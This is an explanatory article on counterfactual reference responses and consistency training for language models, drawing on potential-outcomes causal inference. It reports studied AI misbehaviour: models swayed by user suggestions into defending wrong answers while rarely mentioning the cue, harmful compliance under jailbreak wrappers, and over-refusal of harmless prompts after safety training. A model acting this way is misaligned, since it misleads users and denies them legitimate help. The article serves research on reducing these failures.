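# Counterfactual reference responses for training and evaluating language models

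## What is a counterfactual reference response?

A counterfactual reference response is an answer used in place of a missing correct one when training or testing a language model. The developer changes one thing about the situation, usually the wording of the prompt, and takes the model's answer under that change, or an estimate of it. The developer then trains the model to imitate this answer, or judges the model's ordinary answer against it. The word "counterfactual" comes from the study of cause and effect, where it refers to what would have happened under other conditions. Researchers mostly use other names for these methods (consistency training, self-distillation, recontextualisation), which makes it harder to see how much they have in common.

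The running example comes from *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, was given a multiple-choice question about oil spills. Without a nudge, the model reasoned that spills typically reduce the availability of nutrients, which supports option A. When the prompt nudged it towards option B, it reasoned that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on net. Suppose that A is right and that the nudge is the user's remark "I think the answer is B." Then the model could produce the better answer, but an irrelevant remark stopped it from doing so.

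Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, call such a remark a cue, meaning text that points to one option but offers no valid evidence for it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists several cues, including a supposed answer key pasted above the question and a line that attributes the answer to a Stanford professor. The request without the cue is the clean prompt, and the same request with the cue is the wrapped prompt. Both terms come from Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user.

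Chua and colleagues found that, on questions kept out of training, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when the user suggested it. When they checked the model's explanations by hand, only 4% of those that went along with a user's suggestion mentioned it. Someone reading the argument for B would therefore usually be unable to tell that it came from the user's suggestion.

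### Prompts, responses and training targets

A prompt is the text that goes into a model, and a response (or completion) is the text that comes out. The model does not hold one stored response for each prompt. It writes in small units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

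$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. Lambert (2025) calls this distribution the policy in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Any single response is one draw from the distribution, so "the model's answer" is always shorthand. Changing the prompt changes the distribution. For example, a model asked the wrapped oil question ten times might choose B seven times and A three times, and removing the cue would shift those proportions.

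Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a prompt and a target response $y^*$. It adjusts the parameters to make the target more probable, which amounts to minimising

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

This expression does not measure the quality of the target. If the argument for option B replaces the target, training will make that argument more likely.

Preference training asks for less. A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, of which a person or another model has marked one, $y_w$, as better than the other, $y_l$. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score $r(x, y)$. The standard assumption, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians, is that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

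$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so the comparisons show which response is better but not how good either one is. In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the model to produce responses with high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to the starting model. That literature calls the starting model the "reference model", which is unrelated to a reference response. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves.

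A counterfactual response can be used at more than one of these points. The simplest use is as the target $y^*$ in supervised fine-tuning. It can also be the preferred response in a pair. In one of their comparison methods, Irpan and colleagues took the model's response to the clean prompt as $y_w$ and its response to the wrapped prompt as $y_l$, then trained on the wrapped prompt with that pair.

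### Why the desired response may be missing

The desired response is the one the model ought to give. For the wrapped oil question, it would be a sound argument for A, perhaps with a polite comment on the user's suggestion. Very often, nobody has the text of the desired response.

The simplest reason is that good demonstrations take skilled people and time, as Liu and colleagues point out, and a training set needs a great many of them. People may also lack the expertise to write them. Chua's team checked several hundred model arguments on MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam-style questions, and reported that they could not work out the correct answers themselves. They could judge only whether an argument was coherent, so they could hardly have written the ideal responses.

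Sampling from the model and keeping the best attempt does not always help, because every attempt may share the same flaw. Preference data can hide a shared flaw. Lambert warns that the "chosen" response in a pair is often not correct, only better than the other response. If both samples argue for B, the annotator will choose the more careful argument for B.

Some tasks have no answer key. Liu and colleagues list safety, politeness, tone and creativity among the qualities that are hard to define with a single "correct" response. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition about ancient mysteries. A checker can confirm that the response lists five artefacts, but many different lists would be acceptable.

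A desired response can also go out of date. If a developer revises the guidelines for a model, old target responses may demonstrate the wrong behaviour. Irpan and colleagues call this problem specification staleness.

A reference response can be wrong. Gupta and colleagues' training set contained 239 questions on which the user's suggestion was right. The target for each was the model's own answer without the suggestion. For Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, that target disagreed with the suggestion, and was therefore wrong, on 144 of the questions. For Meta's larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the target was wrong on 114.

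### Four ways to build a reference

To **remove the cue**, the developer deletes "I think the answer is B", records the model's response about the oil spill, and uses it as the reference for the wrapped prompt. Chua and colleagues built a training set this way without needing correct answers, since the method only requires the two responses to agree. Because the reference comes from the model itself, the method works only if the model behaves well without the cue and the cue can be removed. Models tend to favour options according to their position in the list, and Chua and colleagues could not remove that cue because answer choices have to appear in some order.

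A developer can **add helpful context** to the prompt, then keep the response and discard the addition. The response then draws on information or guidance that will be absent in ordinary use. For example, the developer might place a textbook passage on oil and soil above the question, or an instruction to work out the answer before considering the user's opinion. *PragReST* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind for pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. A model wrote the target answers with a script in its prompt that instructed it to consider what the speaker could have said with a different intention. The model in training later saw the questions and target answers without the script.

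A counterfactual reference can be a probability distribution over next tokens at each point in a response, rather than a finished text. In a form of self-distillation that Lambert describes, a model writes a response and then computes these distributions twice, once with a hint or a correct worked example in the prompt and once without. The distributions computed with this help are the reference, and training moves the others towards them without sampling an ideal answer.

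A developer can create the rejected response in a preference pair by removing context from the prompt. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with that constraint and once without it. The poem that follows the constraint becomes the chosen response, and the poem written without it becomes the rejected one.

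A developer can **edit the response** and leave the prompt unchanged. In the oil example, a human or machine editor would keep the layout and the correct parts of the explanation, remove the claim that decomposing oil feeds plants on balance, and change the final choice to A. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, does this at scale. As Lambert describes it, the model answers a prompt, receives a written principle, and revises its answer to fit. This repeats with further principles, and the last revision becomes the training target for the original prompt. Most of the reference comes from the flawed response, but the editor supplies the correction, so the result can be no better than the editor's understanding of what was wrong.

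**Using a similar harmless prompt** matters most when the request itself is the problem. A jailbreak wraps a dangerous request in something, such as a role-play, that gets a model to answer when it would otherwise refuse. Removing the role-play leaves a clean prompt, but the request might still be for bomb-making instructions. A benign counterpart replaces that request, perhaps with a question about how a demolition firm brings down a chimney. XSTest and OR-Bench are existing collections of prompts that look harmful but are not, and Irpan and colleagues used both to test whether a safety-trained model had begun to refuse too much. Testing for excessive refusals is a safer use of harmless prompts than treating their answers as a guide to the harmful case.

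The oil question shows why. A harmless lookalike might ask what a fertiliser spill does to soil nutrients, with the user again suggesting B, "they rise", this time correctly. The model's response could serve as a pattern for tone, length, and how to acknowledge a suggestion, but it would be false as an answer about oil. Because the reference draws on a response to a different request, any comparison between the two answers mixes the effect of harmfulness, or of a wrong suggestion, with the effect of a change of subject.

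### Counterfactual answers and "what if" questions

In a counterfactual reference response, the hypothetical concerns the model. The oil question contains no "what if", and the model need not be able to reason about one. Much research with "counterfactual" in its title instead studies whether a model can reason about hypothetical situations. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) starts from factual questions, such as whether 6 is divisible by 2, and tests how models handle an intervention that changes the premise. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) uses a controlled numerical task in which the model sees a series of input–output pairs, is told which pair to take as the actual observation, and must predict the output that a different input would have produced. In both papers, the hypothetical is part of the question, and the model must reason about it.

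*Would this change your answer?* (2026) is more closely related. It describes training a model to judge claims about its own behaviour. After the model responds to a prompt, a follow-up presents one counterfactual claim about that response, and the training target is the single word Yes or No. The aim is to teach the model to predict its own behaviour. In the oil spill example, this training would teach a model to report that the user's remark had swayed its answer, which is useful, but the target doesn't include a better answer about the oil spill.

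The comparison with medicine, which *Better Think Thrice* also draws, is imperfect. A patient either takes a drug or does not, and the doctor never sees the other outcome for that patient at that moment. With a language model, anyone with access can submit the oil question with and without the remark, many times over, and read both sets of answers. They still cannot observe the desired response to the wrapped prompt, and the clean answer can replace it only under assumptions about what else changing the prompt altered.

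### The alternatives

A developer could hire an ecologist to answer the oil question. Human demonstrations like this add knowledge that the model lacks, whereas the constructions above do so only if somebody supplies it in the added context or the edit. Human demonstrations are also slow and expensive to produce, and they stay fixed once written. Lambert judges that strong models now write better answers than most people can produce at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

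That suggests using responses from a stronger model instead, which is called distillation. This works well when a stronger model exists, but the developer of the most capable model doesn't have one to use. Stronger models can also follow cues in the prompt. In tests by Irpan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model far more capable than GPT-3.5-Turbo, picked the user's wrong suggestion on about 14% of questions before any consistency training. If a developer shows the stronger model the wrapped prompt, its responses may have the same fault that the developer is trying to fix.

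A reward signal doesn't require a target, since someone only has to say which of two responses is better. Most people find that easier than writing a good response. For tasks without an answer key, developers can also write a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks one by one. But the scores are a proxy, and Liu and colleagues note that a model under training may exploit weaknesses in the reward model to improve its score without improving its answers. Sycophancy makes this worse, because a well-made argument for B can persuade an annotator who knows no ecology. In the hand-checked MMLU sample, Chua and colleagues found that 27.2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses followed a cue to a wrong answer and defended it coherently. An annotator who rewarded such responses would teach the model to argue well for whatever the user had suggested.

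Counterfactual references have the advantage when the model already behaves well under some condition that the developer can create. They take few resources to produce, and because they come from the current model, they reflect its present abilities and guidelines. They are also limited by what the model knows. Irpan and colleagues say that consistency training teaches no new good behaviour and only makes existing good behaviour hold up more widely. If the model gets the oil question wrong even without the user's remark, removing the remark will not produce a useful reference.

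## When can the answer to one prompt stand in for the missing answer to another?

Statisticians met this problem in farming and medicine. A farmer can sow a plot with only one variety of wheat in a season, so the yield the other variety would have produced there is missing. The potential-outcomes framework provides a notation for such missing results and a set of assumptions under which an observed result can replace one. Most of the framework carries over to prompts, but it does not specify what a good answer would be, which training on clean-prompt answers also depends on.

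### Potential outcomes

The framework begins with a 1923 essay on crop trials, which appeared in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Jerzy Neyman pictured one urn for each crop variety. Each urn holds one ball for every plot in the field, marked with the yield that the variety would give on that plot. When the experimenter draws a ball, the balls for the same plot disappear from all the other urns, so the experimenter sees only one variety's yield for each plot. The purpose of the trial is to compare the average yield across all the balls in one urn with the average in another.

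Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, recommended random assignment wherever possible, but argued that carefully controlled data without it could also serve. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, reduced the approach to a few terms. A unit is whatever the treatment acts on, such as a plot, a patient or a school pupil. Each unit $i$ has one outcome under the treatment, $Y_i(1)$, and one under the alternative or control, $Y_i(0)$. The effect on that unit is the difference between them, and the average effect is the mean difference over all the units:

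$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0), \qquad \tau = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$$

For prompts, the unit is one question put to one model with fixed settings. The treatment is the added remark "I think the answer is B", so $Y_i(1)$ is the response to the prompt with the remark and $Y_i(0)$ is the response to the prompt without it. The effect is a difference between outcomes, so each response has to be given a score, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gets the oil question right without the remark and wrong with it, the effect of the remark on that question is −1.

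Holland stresses that the effect of a treatment is always relative to another treatment. The remark may have one effect compared with silence and another compared with a neutral sentence such as "Take your time", so a developer has to choose which comparison to make.

Holland's "fundamental problem of causal inference" is that nobody can observe the outcomes of both treatment and control on the same unit. One way round it, which he calls statistical, is to give the treatment to some units and the control to others, then compare the averages. The other, which he calls scientific, relies on the unit staying the same. For example, someone who switches on a light feels sure the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment ago and nothing else has changed.

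Running the same question with and without the remark is an example of what Holland calls the scientific solution. It assumes temporal stability, meaning that the response to the clean prompt does not depend on when the developer asks, and causal transience, meaning that the earlier run does not affect the later one. Both are very plausible for a model with frozen parameters and a fresh conversation for each run, but they are still assumptions. Imbens and Rubin (2015) count the same object at a later time as a different unit, and this distinction matters if a company updates its model between the two runs.

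Holland adds that he would learn little from the test with the switch if the light had already been flickering on its own. A language model's responses to the same prompt also vary, because each is drawn at random, so a careful comparison uses many responses to each prompt or the probabilities of the responses.

### The conditions, applied to prompts

Reruns are not always possible. A developer may have only logs of past conversations, in which each user either offered a suggestion or didn't. Four conditions must hold for the developer to learn the effect of suggestions from such logs, and some of them matter for reruns too.

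Consistency requires that the response recorded under a condition be the potential outcome that the condition was meant to define. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) treats this in two steps, first defining the counterfactual outcome and then linking it to the observed data. The first step takes some care with prompts, because "the user suggests B" could mean "I think the answer is B", "It's obviously B" or a paragraph of argument, and a model may respond differently to each. Imbens and Rubin describe the same problem with two aspirin tablets, one of which has lost strength with age. Their remedies also work for prompts. A developer can treat each wording as a separate treatment, or define the treatment as a random draw from a fixed list of wordings. Using a coarser outcome also helps, since two wordings may lead the model to choose the same option even when its explanations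 differ.

The next condition, no interference, is that the treatment of one unit does not affect the outcome of another. Agricultural researchers leave unfertilised strips between plots so that fertiliser does not leach from one into the next. The equivalent for prompts is to start a new conversation each time. If a developer asks the clean question and then the wrapped one in the same conversation, the model can read its earlier answer and may repeat it. Training breaks the condition by design, because an update on one question changes the parameters that produce the answers to all the others. The potential outcomes are therefore defined for one fixed version of the model.

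Exchangeability means that the units under the two conditions are comparable. Imbens and Rubin use four invented patients to show what happens without it. Surgery would give them 7, 5, 5 and 7 years of life, and a drug would give them 1, 6, 1 and 8, so surgery is better by two years on average. But if a doctor knows these outcomes in advance and gives each patient the better treatment, the two surgical patients live 7 and 5 years, the two on the drug live 6 and 8, and surgery looks worse by a year. Chat logs can mislead in the same way. Users may offer suggestions mostly on questions they find hard, in which case accuracy in the logs will be lower after suggestions even if the model ignores them all. Random assignment removes the problem. Running every question both with and without a suggestion also removes it, because each question is then compared with itself.

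Finally, overlap requires that every kind of unit could have appeared under either condition. With $Z_i = 1$ for a question that came with a suggestion and $X_i$ for its recorded features, such as subject and difficulty, exchangeability and overlap become

$$\big(Y_i(1), Y_i(0)\big) \perp Z_i \mid X_i, \qquad 0 < P(Z_i = 1 \mid X_i) < 1$$

The symbol $\perp$ means statistical independence. Among questions with the same recorded features, knowing whether a suggestion was present doesn't help predict how the model would do under either condition. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The Central Role of the Propensity Score*, call the two assumptions together strong ignorability and show that they allow unbiased estimates of the average effect from data without random assignment. The Oxford lecture notes *Causal assumptions* describe a stricter version, which keeps the probability of a suggestion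 at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, because estimates otherwise become too variable. If 9,997 of 10,000 logged chemistry questions came with a suggestion, the estimate of how the model does on chemistry questions without one would depend on only three questions.

Overlap fails completely when a prompt has no clean version. For example, if a user writes "Here is my proof that the answer is B, please check it", the supposed cue is the thing to be checked, so deleting it leaves nothing to answer.

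In *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) asked, among other things, whether angrier wording changes how readers judge a social dilemma posted online. They had a language model rewrite existing posts to sound angrier. No reader had judged the rewritten posts, so they trained a second model to predict the judgements. A developer studying a language model's own responses has an easier task because they can submit the edited prompt to the model. In both cases, a rewrite meant to add anger may also change other things.

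### What the model would say and what it ought to say

When all four conditions hold, the developer knows what the model would have said about the oil spill if the user had kept quiet. This is a fact about the model, and the developer can estimate it more precisely by taking more samples.

Calling a response desired is a judgement about how the model ought to behave, so even a thousand runs of the clean prompt can't establish which response is desired. The runs might show that the model picks A 90% of the time, but ecologists must determine whether A is right, and whoever sets the model's intended behaviour must decide whether it should comment on the user's suggestion.

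What a model would have said if it had been honest, or better informed, is a well-defined potential outcome only if we specify the action that would have made it so. This follows from Imbens and Rubin's rule of "no causation without manipulation". They call the sentence "she has long hair because she is a girl" ill-defined as a causal claim, since it specifies no action that would have made her a boy. "If the model had been honest" specifies no action either. A developer could add an instruction to the prompt, retrain the model or edit the response, and each would produce a different text. Once the developer picks one, the question has an answer, but it describes what the model does under some condition rather than which response is desired.

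Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* makes a similar point about inferring human preferences from behaviour. A statistical model of shoppers might include a variable for how much each person values each drink. If people like cold drinks on warm days and the data contain no temperatures, the model can predict purchases fairly well while getting the preferences wrong. Steinhardt notes that calling a variable "the utility function" does not make it one. Likewise, a response labelled the reference may not be the desired one. A developer who can perfectly predict a model's clean answers knows how the model behaves but may have learned nothing about oil.

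### Two assumptions behind a clean-prompt reference

Let $x$ be a clean prompt and $w(x)$ the same prompt wrapped in a cue. As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over responses. Let $\pi^*$ be the desired distribution, which may spread its probability over many acceptable responses. A developer who trains on clean answers acts as if

$$\pi^*(y \mid w(x)) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The left side is missing and the right side can be sampled. The equation follows from two assumptions:

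$$\pi^*(y \mid w(x)) = \pi^*(y \mid x) \qquad \text{(cue irrelevance)}$$

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \qquad \text{(clean competence)}$$

Cue irrelevance is a requirement on the task, namely that adding the cue doesn't change what a good response would be. Clean competence requires the model to respond well when the cue is absent. The equation could also hold by luck when both conditions fail, but developers wouldn't want to rely on this. For example, the model might wrongly choose B on the clean prompt, and the user might then add a fact that makes B correct.

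Cue irrelevance fails when the remark contains evidence. "I tested the soil after the spill and the nitrogen had gone up" reports a measurement that the model should explain, and a clean reference would teach it to ignore that measurement. "I think the answer is B" offers no data on how oil affects soil, but if users who make suggestions are usually right, it still gives an unsure model some reason to believe B.

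The assumption also fails slightly in almost every case, because it applies to the whole text of the response. A good reply to the wrapped oil question might politely explain why B is wrong. The clean response doesn't, because it was written for a user who had suggested nothing. For many purposes, a developer needs only the weaker assumption that the two desired responses choose the same option. But supervised fine-tuning on the full clean response trains the model not to mention the user's remark, as well as to choose A.

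Clean competence fails most obviously when the model does not know the answer. In Gupta and colleagues' study, users suggested the right option on 239 questions. The suggestions did not change which option was correct, so in that sense the cue was irrelevant, but Gemma-2-2B-it's clean answer was wrong on 144 of the questions.

Competence can also fail because a "clean" prompt is only free of one particular cue. If the model favours whichever option comes first, deleting the user's remark won't remove that bias, and the reference will have it too.

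When the assumptions hold only roughly, the errors add up in a simple way. Let $d$ be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). By the triangle inequality,

$$d\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid w(x)),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le d\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid w(x)),\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) + d\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

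The error in the reference is at most the sum of the failures of cue irrelevance and clean competence. For example, suppose we measure only which option the model chooses, and a good model would always pick A, with or without the remark. If the actual model picks A in nine clean runs out of ten, the reference is off by 0.1. If it picks B in seven wrapped runs out of ten, its behaviour there is off by 0.7. The clean answers are imperfect but much better than the ones they would replace, which is often good enough for training.

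The assumption of clean competence can be tested against an answer key or an expert, where either exists. The assumption of cue irrelevance has to be judged by someone thinking about the task, and can't be settled by sampling from the model. Agreement between the clean and wrapped answers doesn't support either assumption, since a model can give the same wrong answer to both prompts.

### A worked example

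The following numbers are invented. A developer has 100 multiple-choice questions and a wrapped version of each, in which the user suggests an option without giving any evidence. The model always takes its most probable next token, so each prompt has exactly one answer. (With random draws, the developer would also have to decide how to pair them.) The model gets 80 questions right clean and 60 right wrapped, as follows:

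| | Right when wrapped | Wrong when wrapped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| **Wrong when clean** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Imbens and Rubin's aspirin example has the same four cells: the headache may go away only with the tablet, only without it, either way, or not at all. The remark lowers the score on 25 questions, raises it on 5 and leaves it unchanged on 70. The average effect is (5 − 25)/100, or a loss of 20 percentage points.

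Suppose the developer uses every clean answer as the reference for its wrapped prompt, and training works perfectly, so the model always gives the clean answer. This corrects 25 wrong answers but replaces 5 right answers with wrong ones, perhaps because the user's suggestion was correct in those cases. Of the other 70 answers, 55 stay right and 15 stay wrong. Accuracy on the wrapped prompts rises from 60% to 80%, the maximum possible with clean references.

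The developer can fill in the middle of this table by running each question both ways and counting the results. The totals alone would not be enough, because totals of 80 and 60 fit anything from 20 repairs with no spoiled answers to 40 repairs with 20 spoiled. In a crop trial, the experimenter learns only the totals, since each plot grows one variety. Splawa-Neyman faced this problem when he worked out the error of a field trial. His formula required the correlation between the yields of two varieties on the same plot, which he could not estimate directly. He advised assuming a perfect correlation, at the risk of overstating the error.

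The count matters because an average can hide spoiled answers. Holland warns that when effects vary widely between units, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about. A net gain of 20 could include 5 spoiled answers or none, and the developer would want to know if those 5 answered questions about drug doses.

### What filtering needs and costs

One remedy is to keep only the correct references. A perfect filter would drop 20 of the 100 clean answers: 5 that would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 15 for which the wrapped answer was also wrong. The other 80 would still correct 25 wrapped answers. If training changed nothing on the dropped questions, wrapped accuracy would reach 85% instead of 80%.

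Such a filter requires knowing which answers are right, which gives up the main appeal of clean references. It can still make sense where an answer key or a capable judge exists, though a real judge will make mistakes. Given 80 right references and 20 wrong ones, a judge that accepted 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones would pass 72 right and 4 wrong. The share of wrong references would fall from 20% to about 5%, but 8 right ones would be lost.

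Without an answer key, a developer might filter questions by whether their answers agree. Keeping only the questions on which several clean samples agree removes some guesses but keeps confident mistakes. Keeping only the questions on which the clean and wrapped answers agree would be worse, because it would remove all 25 repairs along with the 5 spoiled answers and leave the model with nothing to learn.

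Even a perfect filter reduces coverage. It drops the questions the model finds hardest, so the model gets no training on how to treat a user's suggestion on those questions. If the model is also most easily swayed when it is unsure, the filter removes the cases where the training would have been most useful.

Filtering also distorts measurement. On the 80 questions that pass the filter, the model answers all 80 correctly when the prompt is clean and 55 when it is wrapped, a drop of 31 percentage points. The true drop over all 100 questions is 20 points. The filter removes every question on which the remark helped, so measuring the remark's effect on the filtered set overstates the harm by about half.

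## How does the answer to a clean prompt become a training target?

In the original method, bias-augmented consistency training, Chua and colleagues (2024) took GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses to clean prompts, without filtering them, and trained the model to give the same responses when a cue was present. Later methods kept the pairs of clean and wrapped prompts, but some match activations inside the network and others match the probabilities of words the model has just written.

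### Copying the clean response

For the oil question, the developer saves the model's step-by-step response to the clean prompt as the reference $y$, then picks an option at random and adds a remark in its favour. Supervised fine-tuning on this wrapped prompt minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid w(x)), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before training. The reference stays fixed while $\theta$ changes.

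The suggested option has to be random. If the user's remark always favoured a wrong option, the model could do well in training by avoiding whatever the user suggested. A random suggestion is sometimes right and gives no information about which option the reference will choose.

Chua and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs, half with step-by-step reasoning and half with only a final answer. They added 10,000 ordinary instructions, with responses from the same model, to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. They used GPT-4 to write 64 paraphrases of the user's remark and varied where the remark appeared in the prompt.

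Any further training on a model's own output might change how it reacts to suggestions. As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same amount of text, but paired each clean response with the clean prompt that produced it. If consistency training does better than this control, the improvement comes from pairing clean responses with wrapped prompts.

### The biased reasoning rate

To measure the effect of a cue, Chua and colleagues use the biased reasoning rate. Let $b$ be a wrong option and $w_b(x)$ the prompt wrapped in a cue that favours it. Averaged over questions, the rate is

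$$\text{BRR} = P(\text{chooses } b \mid w_b(x)) - P(\text{chooses } b \mid x)$$

If a model chooses B in seven of ten wrapped runs of the oil question and in one of ten clean runs, its rate on that question is 60 percentage points. In potential-outcomes notation, this is the effect of the cue on an outcome that is 1 if the model chooses $b$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the clean rate removes the mistakes that the model makes without the user's suggestion. A model that has learned to avoid suggestions will score below zero. The rate should be reported with a measure of accuracy, because a model that ignores every suggestion, including good ones, will score zero.

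Consistency training cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate for user suggestions from 23% to 3% on subject-matter tests kept out of training, a reduction of 86%. The control lowered it only to 16%. Chua and colleagues also tested eight cues that the training had not included, and the average rate for these fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% in the control. The reduction on these other cues was only about half as large when training used a single wording of the remark instead of the paraphrases.

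The improvement varied widely between cues. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the share of correct answers that the model abandoned fell from 50% to 17%. When the prompt contained a written argument for a wrong option, the rate fell only from 67% to 59%. The researchers suggest that most cues make the model fixate on one option, whereas an argument gives it bad reasoning steps to copy. Bias towards an option's position in the list hardly changed, perhaps because there was no text for the model to learn to ignore.

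After training, accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as in the control. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes exactly. Cue irrelevance does not hold in those tasks, because the correct response depends on the user's mistaken text.

Training on user suggestions reduced the effect of several added cues, but it did not make the model less sensitive to wording. Chua and colleagues reworded each question ten ways and measured the spread of the answers in bits, where 0 means the same answer every time and 1 corresponds to an even split between two answers. The spread was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 afterwards, and the control also scored 1.10.

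### Matching what happens inside the model

A reference can also consist of a model's internal activations. Irpan and colleagues trained models to have similar activations on the two prompts, which they call activation consistency training. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, carries a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. When the user's remark comes before the oil question, the model can use it in computing the numbers for later tokens, so the numbers for "nutrients" may differ from those in the clean prompt even though the word is the same.

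The training loss is the average squared distance between the two sets of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t,\,l}\ \big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(w(x)) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and token position $t$. The activations from the clean prompt come from the original model and stay fixed. The average covers only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts, because training on all positions made the models behave erratically. This shared ending may include the whole oil question if the remark comes first, or little more than the marker that closes the prompt if the remark comes last. The loss uses no response, so the model has no wording to copy.

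To test whether matching activations would help, Irpan and colleagues first copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped prompt. This raised the share of questions on which the model resisted a wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training the model to produce similar activations itself raised that share to only 64%.

The main sycophancy experiments covered four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Gemma 3 27B, resistance to wrong suggestions rose from 67.8% to 79.5% when the researchers trained on clean responses and to 80.1% when they trained on activations. Gemini, which had less room to improve, went from 86.0% to 89.2% with responses and 86.7% with activations. Accuracy on clean questions stayed about the same or rose in most cases.

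The methods reach similar scores but change the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, training on responses moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while training on activations barely reduced the loss on the clean responses.

### Adding the bad response as a contrast

In the preference-pair variant, which marks the clean response $y_w$ as better than the wrapped one $y_l$, direct preference optimisation minimises

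$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid w(x))}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y_w \mid w(x))} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid w(x))}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y_l \mid w(x))}\right]\right)$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly a change in the model's preferences affects the loss. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall because the clean response has become more likely or because the other response has become less likely.

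In Irpan and colleagues' tests, this variant was the best method for the smallest model, raising Gemma 2 2B's resistance to 72%, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's resistance from 86% to 73%. A likely reason is that the labels are often wrong for a model that already resists. If Gemini chooses A with or without the remark, one of two equally good responses is still labeled as bad, and training penalizes it. Gemma 2 2B gave in to about half of the suggestions, so many more of its pairs contained a real mistake.

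### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

For a jailbreak, the clean prompt is the plain harmful request and the reference is usually a refusal. Here Irpan and colleagues did filter the examples, keeping only those in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. Such a filter is much easier to apply than one for the oil question, since recognising a refusal requires no knowledge of chemistry. It also removes cases where the model's behaviour needs no correction.

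The following results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests, so lower numbers are better. The prompts from XSTest and WildJailbreak only look harmful, so a helpful model should answer them.

| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildguardTest attacks that succeed | XSTest prompts answered | WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
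| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Clean responses | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference pairs | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older model's responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Training on clean responses stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. The filter helps explain this over-refusal. It keeps only references that are refusals, so the training data has no examples of unusual but harmless requests that the model should answer. The model can then easily reduce its training loss by refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak.

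The two harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, all chosen for looking suspicious, so it is less clear how much over-refusal the training would cause in ordinary use. Over-refusal also varied between models. On Gemma 3 27B, the same training cut successful ClearHarm attacks from 76.4% to 11.0% without changing the share of XSTest prompts answered, though the share of WildJailbreak prompts answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4%. Irpan and colleagues add that some milder settings for Gemini reduced helpfulness less. They expect that adding harmless prompts with proper answers to the training data would reduce over-refusal, but they did not test this.

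### Does the reference have to come from the current model?

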